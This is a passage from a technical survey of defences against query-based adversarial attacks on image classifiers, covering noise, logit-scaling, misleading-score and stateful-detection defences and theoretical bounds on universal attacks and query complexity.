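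NES can instead use larger probes. On CIFAR-10, it almost never failed when its probes and the noise were both 0.01. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that small noise neutralises most query attacks and barely reduces accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work of this kind overestimated the effect because it did not account for larger probes. When they tuned each attack's probe size and number of repeats, noise of 0.02 made Bandits fail on 53.6% of ImageNet images on a ResNet-50, but Square Attack on only 10.1%. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%.

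They also proved that the chance of a wrong decision in random search is at most $2L\nu\sqrt{d}/|h|$, where $h$ is the true change in the loss and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that this upper bound can't guarantee that the defence misleads attackers, which would require a lower bound. The bound is also uninformative when the noise is large. A Gaussian step of size $\mu$ changes the loss by at most about $L\mu\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is at least about $2\nu/\mu$, which exceeds 100% once the noise is more than half the size of the step.

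### Noise in the hidden layers

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the network's internal activations instead. Their analysis treats the loss as linear over a short step. If a typical proposal changes the loss by $a$, and the noise typically changes the difference between two readings by $b$, the same assumptions give a wrong decision with probability

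$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{b}{a}.$$

The probability is 25% when $b = a$ and approaches 50% as the noise grows, so at worst the attacker's decisions become random. On VGG-19, Nguyen and colleagues found that moving images towards misclassification increased the loss's sensitivity to internal noise relative to its sensitivity to input changes, so the defence should get stronger during an attack.

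The right amount of noise varies greatly between networks. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, the best standard deviation ranged from 0.35 on VGG-16 to 3.0 on ResNet-50. Noise in the input or hidden layers can also change the label near the decision boundary, unlike a defence that alters only the scores. This disturbs label-only attacks but gives ordinary users some wrong answers.

### Scores that point the wrong way

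Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed AAA, a defence that reverses changes in the margin between logits instead of adding noise. It divides the possible margins into intervals 6 units long and reverses the order within each. For a true margin between 0 and 6, the simplest version aims to return 6 minus that margin. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the returned margin rise from 1 to 2 and rejects the step. The predicted label stays the same because the returned margin is still positive.

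AAA also adjusts the model's confidence to improve its calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AAA reduced this error from 5.4% to 4.3% and left accuracy at about 77%.

With an $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 9.3%. The network kept 62.5% accuracy with AAA, compared with 50.5% with input noise and 51.1% for an adversarially trained version. AAA helped much less against NES, which left even the undefended network with 64.9% accuracy.

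These results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the reversal. Chen and colleagues found that adapted attacks weakened the simple version, so they proposed a smoother one based on a sine curve. *Random Logit Scaling* later presented an adaptive attack on the sine version. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

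### Random scaling of the logits

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling*, RLS, multiplies all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. Their order doesn't change, so neither does the label. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

Suppose a model has two classes with logits 2 and 1. The true margin between the probabilities is 0.46, but the model returns 0.24 if $m = 0.5$ and 0.99 if $m = 5$. If an attack stores a reading taken with a small $m$, it may reject real improvements long afterwards.

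The next table shows attack success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 1,000 images, an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Accuracy change (points) | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | −2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Hidden-layer noise | −0.2 | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
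| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

RLS with the wider range gives the best protection against all four attacks, but Square Attack still succeeded on nearly half of the images, in an average of only 14 queries. Most of these successes probably came from the starting stripes or the first few squares, before misleading feedback could hinder the attack much.

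On ResNet-18, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square Attack's success rate against the wider range only from 44.5% to 46.2%. *Random Logit Scaling* interprets this as genuine robustness, but the decision boundary is unchanged, so a stalled search is a better explanation. Averaging answers can partly restart the search. Against the narrower range on the same network, averaging 100 answers raised the success rate to 74.1%, from 40.5% with single answers and 1,000 steps.

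RLS makes confidence scores less reliable. The expected calibration error on ResNet-18 rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. That would matter in medical uses, for example, where a doctor may act only on confident predictions.

### A broken map from true to returned margin

*Dashed Line Defense* (DLD) is designed to mislead an attacker whether they follow falling or rising margins. Like AAA, it works in intervals of 6, but within each interval, narrow strips alternate between two formulas. For a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6, the model returns either $1.8 + 0.7L$ or $1.8 - 0.3L$, depending on the strip. Against this defence, an ordinary random search makes steady progress until it gets stuck.

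| True margin | Returned margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 5.37 | Current image |
| 4.9 | 5.23 | Accept |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | Accept |
| 4.4 | 4.88 | Reject |
| 2.0 | 3.20 | Reject |
| 1.1 | 1.47 | Reject |

Once the search has stored a margin of 0.45, every better image in the interval returns a higher margin, so the search can escape only with a single step that changes the label. Such readings would also mislead ordinary users, because in a two-class model, replacing a margin of 4.5 with 0.45 would lower the reported confidence from 98.9% to 61.1%.

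The paper tests DLD on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The attacks are the ordinary Square Attack and three versions adapted to misleading feedback. The table shows how many images a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary attack | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
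| Input noise, 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA's simple version looks like the best defence against attacks that haven't adapted to it, but it is the weakest against those that have. DLD holds up much better. The attack that did best against DLD sometimes accepts worse images. It left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so it was nearly as successful with DLD's feedback as with unaltered feedback. This suggests that DLD makes the scores almost useless to such an attacker, who still fools the network on about 40% of the images. The evidence covers only one attack family and adaptations that the defence's own designers chose.

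DLD also has a theorem for a version that chooses between the two formulas at random with equal probability. If the margin starts at 6 or more and no step changes it by more than 0.5, an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most $0.5^{11}$, or 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries. Yet Square Attack succeeded on about 30% of images against the random version. The assumptions evidently fail for many images, since large squares can change the margin a lot and some images start close to the boundary. The paper recommends the fixed version because repeated queries reveal more about the random one.

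### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses the model's own gradients to choose misleading scores. For each query, it looks for probabilities that keep the same top class but make the loss appear to fall in a different direction from the true one. This adds about 15% to the time per prediction and, unlike RLS and DLD, requires the model's weights.

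If the true and apparent gradients differ by an angle $\theta$ and the steps are very small, random search makes a wrong decision with probability $\theta/\pi$. Javeri and colleagues measured this angle during Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images and found an average of about 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. At 27 degrees, random search would decide wrongly 15% of the time, and a step along the apparent gradient would still make 89% as much progress as one along the true gradient. The angle alone therefore seems too small to explain how well the defence works.

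Gradient confusion works on many of the tests. With 1,000 queries and an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images against an undefended ResNet-18, 30.7% with gradient confusion, 43.4% with AAA and 47.3% with RLS. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, gradient confusion reduced the success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, compared with 26.7% for AAA.

Gradient confusion looked better than AAA and RLS when Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. The stronger attack succeeded on 40.5% of images with AAA, 36.2% with RLS and 30.1% with gradient confusion. The 30.1% understates the risk, because the ordinary attack had already reached 33.8% against gradient confusion, but even that is lower than the figures for the other two defences.

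The defence doesn't reduce accuracy, but it distorts the scores more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA.

### Remembering past queries

Another approach is to detect the attack instead of distorting the scores. Most query attacks send many versions of one image, while ordinary users mostly send unrelated images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a neural network to turn each query into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector stores these lists and flags a query if the average distance from its list to the nearest earlier lists is below a threshold. The service can then ban the account.

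*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes stateful defences as having a feature extractor, a store of queries, a threshold and a response such as rejection or a ban. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. The 2019 detector used a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. If honest traffic behaved the same way, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. The rate may be higher in real traffic, since users send consecutive video frames or several edits of one photograph. For this reason, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare single queries.

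Storing and searching the query history also takes memory and computation. At one kilobyte per query, a million queries fill a manageable gigabyte, but comparing each with all the earlier ones takes about 500 billion comparisons. The 2019 detector cleared its store after each detection. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that that detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries and worked only on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Blacklight was designed to scale better, and according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, it cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as zero.

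Adaptive attacks have since evaded several detectors that rely on similarity between images, including Blacklight. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) therefore also examines how the model's scores change over time. A detector can catch label-only attacks as well as score-based ones, and it makes a flagged query hurt the attacker more than other queries do. But it has no related queries to compare when an attacker builds an image using a surrogate model and submits it once.

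### When labels and transfer still work

AAA, RLS, DLD and gradient confusion are all designed to keep the predicted label, so a label-only attack gets essentially the same answers as it would from an undefended model. This matters more now than in 2022, when Chen and colleagues introduced AAA and argued that label-only attacks were not a practical threat because they needed thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based attacks. In untargeted $l_\infty$ attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack now needs only two to three times as many queries as the score-based Square Attack, so an attacker who meets one of these defences can ignore the scores.

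A defence that stops only score-based attacks therefore shows that those attacks depend on undistorted scores, but not that the model is more robust. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness and would raise a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack in an undesirable way. This effect resembles gradient masking. Evaluators should remove such a defence, or attack the model using only its predicted labels, before comparing the model with others.

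Defenders reply that a service faces real attackers with limited budgets, not the worst case. An attacker may not know which defence is in place, and finding out takes queries and effort. *Random Logit Scaling* adds that forcing an attacker to send more queries makes the attack easier to detect. This is a reasonable argument for a service that already limits queries, provided that it measures how many queries the most efficient remaining attack needs. For untargeted $l_\infty$ attacks, that number has become low. Score defences should delay targeted attacks for longer, because label-only methods remain much slower for them.

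Noise defences can also supplement adversarial training. Qin and colleagues added input noise of 0.05 to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which raised Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6% and lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 61.6% to 58.2%. If an attacker averages away the noise, the protection from adversarial training remains.

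## What can be proved about attacking any classifier

The attacks described so far have measured success rates, but none is guaranteed to succeed. Even Square Attack's convergence theorem doesn't show that the attack will succeed. Some theorems guarantee success against every classifier, but only for inputs from certain distributions and for certain kinds of changes to them. Other theorems give the minimum number of queries that even an ideal attacker needs against some classifiers.

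### Coin flips and concentration

The guarantees depend on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Suppose you flip 10,000 fair coins. About half of all sequences have at most 5,000 heads. The standard deviation is only 50 heads, so most of the other sequences can be brought into this set by changing a few flips. A sequence with 5,060 heads needs 60 changes, and 99% of all sequences need at most 116. By comparison, two random sequences differ in about 5,000 places.

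Something similar holds for any set that isn't too small, however irregular it is. Let $S$ be a set of sequences, and let $S_b$ contain every sequence that at most $b$ changes can turn into a member of $S$. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand:

$$P(S_b) \geq 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{P(S)}.$$

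Here $n$ is the number of coordinates, or coins in this example. The bound holds for any product distribution, meaning one whose coordinates are independent. The coordinates can be dice rolls or real numbers instead of coin flips. The distance is the Hamming distance, which counts how many coordinates differ, regardless of how much they differ.

If $S$ contains 1% of the probability, the bound puts 99% of all inputs within about $3.03\sqrt{n}$ changes of it.

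| Coordinates | Changes needed | Share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 304 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.3% |

### Why errors are close to most inputs

Now let $S$ be a classifier's error set, the inputs it labels wrongly. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with 10,000 coordinates, then 99% of inputs can be turned into errors by changing at most 304 coordinates. This bound depends only on the size of the error set, so it applies equally to a convolutional network, a transformer or a decision tree.

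Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved a version for any concentrated space. They define $\alpha(b)$ as the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set with probability at least one half. Their theorem has two parts:

- If the classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, more than half of all inputs are within $b_1$ of an error.
- If $\alpha(b_2)$ is also at most $\gamma$, a share of at least $1-\gamma$ is within $b_1+b_2$ of an error.

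The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose at most half of the inputs are within $b_1$ of an error. The remaining inputs form a set $T$ with probability at least one half, so at most $\alpha(b_1)$ of all inputs are further than $b_1$ from $T$. The error set is larger than that, so it contains a point within $b_1$ of $T$. This contradicts the definition of $T$, which contains only inputs further than $b_1$ from every error. The second part follows because the inputs within $b_1$ of an error make up more than half of the space, so extending the distance by $b_2$ reaches all but at most $\alpha(b_2)$ of all inputs.

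Under Euclidean distance, the theorem covers Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. An "error" here means the classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself. Attacks on images usually assume instead that a small change does not alter the correct label.

The theorem guarantees that errors exist nearby, but it gives no practical way to find them. Suppose a sequence has 5,100 heads and the classifier is wrong on sequences with at most 5,000. Turning over 100 heads would produce an error, but the attacker doesn't know that heads matter. If they turn over 300 coins at random, they will turn over nearly as many tails as heads, and the chance of reaching an error is a few in 100 million.

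### Finding an error one coordinate at a time

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an algorithm that finds these errors in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The attacker needs the target model's predicted labels, the correct label for any input, and a way to draw new inputs from the same distribution, but doesn't need the model's scores, weights or architecture.

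The attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each point it estimates the chance of an error if the coordinates already processed stay fixed and the rest are random. To do this, it fills in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counts how often the classifier is wrong. With a threshold $\lambda$, it then handles each coordinate as follows:

1. If some value would raise the chance of an error by at least $\lambda$, use the value that raises it most.
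2. Otherwise, if the original value would lower the chance by at least $\lambda$, replace it with the best available value.
3. Otherwise, keep the original value.

The table shows three steps with invented numbers and $\lambda = 0.05$.

| Coordinate | Chance before | With the best value | With the original value | Decision | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 | Replace | 0.38 |
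| 2 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Replace | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | Keep | 0.38 |

Once every coordinate is fixed, the chance of an error is either 0 or 1. The attack has removed the large drops, so the original values it keeps change this chance only slightly and don't lower it on average. Over $n$ coordinates, these changes typically add up to at most about $\lambda\sqrt{n}$. If $\lambda$ is small enough, that is too little to bring the chance down to 0, so it almost always ends at 1.

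A smaller $\lambda$ also means more replacements. To raise the error rate from $\mu$ to $\rho$, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack changes an average of at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. The factor of $1/\mu$ makes the result weak against accurate classifiers. Once $\mu$ falls to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound allows the attack to change every coordinate.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, solved this problem by measuring changes as ratios. Their attack, MUCIO, replaces a coordinate if doing so multiplies the chance of an error by at least $e^\lambda$, or if the original value would divide it by at least $e^\lambda$. This rule always prevents a drop from 0.03 to zero, after which the attack can no longer succeed, whereas the older rule with $\lambda = 0.05$ treats that drop as too small to prevent.

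The new bound comes from tracking $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the current chance of an error. This quantity starts at $\ln(1/\mu)$ and has to reach zero. Each replacement reduces it by about $\lambda$ or more, while the values that the attack keeps raise it by an average of at most $\lambda^2/2$ per coordinate. If $K$ is the average number of replacements, then

$$\lambda K - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \leq \ln\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

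The best choice of $\lambda$ gives $K \leq \sqrt{2n\ln(1/\mu)}$. The next table compares the three bounds for 10,000 coordinates and a target error rate of 99%. The existence bound is a maximum for 99% of inputs, while the other two are averages.

| Starting error | Existence bound | Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | MUCIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 231 | 921 | 118 |
| 10% | 263 | 4,604 | 215 |
| 1% | 304 | No useful limit | 304 |

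MUCIO also has a bound on the maximum number of changes, and this bound matches the existence result up to a constant factor. For product distributions and Hamming distance, MUCIO comes closest to a proven universal procedure, because it works against every classifier whose error rate isn't extremely small.

The attack would be very slow in practice, though. An estimate from $k$ random completions can have an error of about $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, and this error must be well below a threshold of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each of the $n$ coordinates therefore needs on the order of $n$ queries, so the whole attack needs at least $n^2$. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, that is 100 million queries, and the settings used in the proofs require far more.

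### Why labels near the input aren't enough

MUCIO's random completions are mostly very different from the original input, even though the final result is close to it. Etesami and colleagues proved that an efficient label-only attack needs such distant queries to work for every error set of a given size.

Suppose an attacker queries only inputs within the permitted distance. Until the attack succeeds, every queried input is correctly classified, so the answers can't guide the search and the attacker might as well have chosen all the queries in advance. For inputs that are sequences of coin flips, Etesami and colleagues showed that no list of polynomially many nearby queries works against every error set containing half of the sequences. They used error sets defined by a hidden pattern of heads and tails, which a list chosen in advance almost never matches.

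The same problem explains why decision-based attacks on images usually start outside the perturbation radius.

### Photographs and small pixel changes

Photographs don't come from a product distribution, because their pixels aren't independent: neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images form a concentrated space. They noted that results of this kind could carry over if a smooth function turned Gaussian noise into realistic images, since small changes to the noise would then make small changes to the image.

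Etesami and colleagues extended MUCIO to dependent coordinates, but this doesn't solve the problem for photographs. Each replacement changes the distribution of the later coordinates, so the attack redraws them and may end up far from the original photograph. The researchers say their results don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

Tests of defended models give some reason to doubt that photographs are concentrated under the usual $l_\infty$ limits. The defended ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard gets nearly 40% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong, yet it still classifies about 35% of images correctly under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. If photographs were strongly concentrated at that radius, nearly all of them would be within 4/255 of an image the model gets wrong. AutoAttack may have missed some of those errors, so this isn't proof.

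No theorem can guarantee that changes within an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 will fool every classifier, even on random noise with independent pixels. Suppose every pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier is wrong only when the first value is below 0.01. Its error rate is 1%, and changing the first value is always enough to cause an error. But a change of at most 0.05 can cause an error only if the first value is below 0.06, so 94% of inputs are safe.

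Euclidean distance favours the attacker more. For the same uniform noise, a standard bound for Gaussian distributions implies that if a classifier's error set has probability 1%, then 99% of images are within about 1.9 of it, regardless of the number of pixels. This is well below the $l_2$ radius of 5 often used on ImageNet.

Finding those errors is harder. For Gaussian inputs with variance one in each coordinate, the corresponding existence bound is about 4.7 in any dimension. The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues guarantees only a distance of order $n^{1/4}$ times a power of $\log n$. With 150,528 coordinates, $n^{1/4}$ is about 20. They acknowledge that this bound isn't tight, so a better algorithm may exist.

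### The fewest queries any attacker needs

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries even an ideal attacker would need. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training examples or any random choices made during training. After $q$ label queries to a two-class model, the attacker can make no more queries and must choose a perturbation map, which assigns a change within the radius to every possible input.

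Let $R(p)$ be the error rate that map $p$ causes, and let $R^*$ be the highest error rate that any map within the radius could cause. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker achieves

$$R(p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}R^*$$

on at least 99% of the training sets that the learner might have received. If the best possible attack causes errors on 40% of inputs, for example, the attacker has to reach 20%.

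Głuch and Urbanke's main theorem relates this number to how much the trained classifier could vary. Let $s$ be the largest share of possible classifiers against which any single map succeeds, and let $\kappa$ be the attacker's permitted chance of failure, here 0.01. Then

$$q \geq \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

There are at most $2^q$ combinations of $q$ yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ maps. Each map works against at most a share $s$ of the classifiers, and together the maps must work against a share of at least $1-\kappa$. If no map works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as an entropy bound, because $s$ is small when training can produce many very different decision boundaries.

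They applied it to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel lines in a plane, one for each class, and the attacker can move a point by a tenth of the distance between the lines. With about $m$ training examples, an attack needs on the order of $m$ queries to come close enough to the best possible result. This target is stricter than reaching half of the best result.

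The bound is high because each part of the decision boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so queries in one place reveal almost nothing about the rest of the boundary. A linear classifier trained on the same data would be much easier to attack, because two binary searches would find two points on its boundary, and those determine the whole line regardless of the number of training examples.

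The second example is a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer that squares its inputs. It has to separate two spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, yet changes of length 0.18 could make it misclassify half of the inputs.

Głuch and Urbanke give a lower bound of order $d$ queries for these networks, again for attacks close to the best possible. They prove it for a simplified error set, a single cap at a random position on one of the spheres, and conjecture that the real networks are at least as hard to attack. Since about $d^2$ numbers describe an ellipsoid, they expect an attack with roughly $d^2$ queries to succeed. For $d = 500$, the number of queries needed could be anywhere from about 500 to 250,000, ignoring constants.

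Another of their theorems shows that more accurate classifiers can require more queries. If training is unlikely to produce an error at any particular point near the data, the minimum is

$$\log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the ordinary error rate, $\eta$ is the error rate under the best attack, and $C$ measures how unevenly errors are spread over the possible inputs. Even with $C = 1$ and $\eta = 50\%$, an error rate of 1% guarantees only 5 queries. The guarantee rises to 64 at an error rate of $10^{-20}$. Each halving of the error rate adds just one query, so this offers little protection to ordinary image classifiers.

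Adding randomness to a classifier can also raise the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that forces an attacker to make on the order of $k$ queries and at most doubles the ordinary error rate. But it works only against changes smaller than the distance between the classes divided by $k\sqrt{d}$. For a 224×224 colour image and $k = 100$, that limit is about 1/39,000 of the distance between the classes, again ignoring constants.

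### Why the attacks and the lower bounds are compatible

A lower bound of $d$ or $m$ queries doesn't rule out a polynomial-time attack. MUCIO uses at least $n^2$ queries for a single input, far more than a lower bound of order $d$. The nearest-neighbour example also has only two coordinates, too few for concentration to give a useful guarantee.

The attackers' tasks also differ. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody allow new queries for every input, while Głuch and Urbanke require one map that works across the whole distribution. Someone attacking a single point near a nearest-neighbour boundary may need to explore only the area around that point, however large the training set is. This is one reason Square Attack can fool a ResNet-50 with far fewer queries than an image has pixel values.

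Square Attack also receives scores, whereas the lower bounds assume that each query returns one of two labels. If each query could return $r$ different answers, the same counting argument would divide the minimum number of queries by $\log_2 r$. This factor is about 10 for a label from 1,000 classes and larger for a full list of scores.

For deep networks trained on photographs, the entropy bound would be useful only if $s$ were very small, and transfer attacks suggest that $s$ may not be that small. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker knows the training algorithm and could train any number of surrogates before sending a query. *Latent Transfer Attack* built its examples on a single ResNet-50, and against transformer-based targets they achieved, on average, more than half of the best possible rate with no queries.
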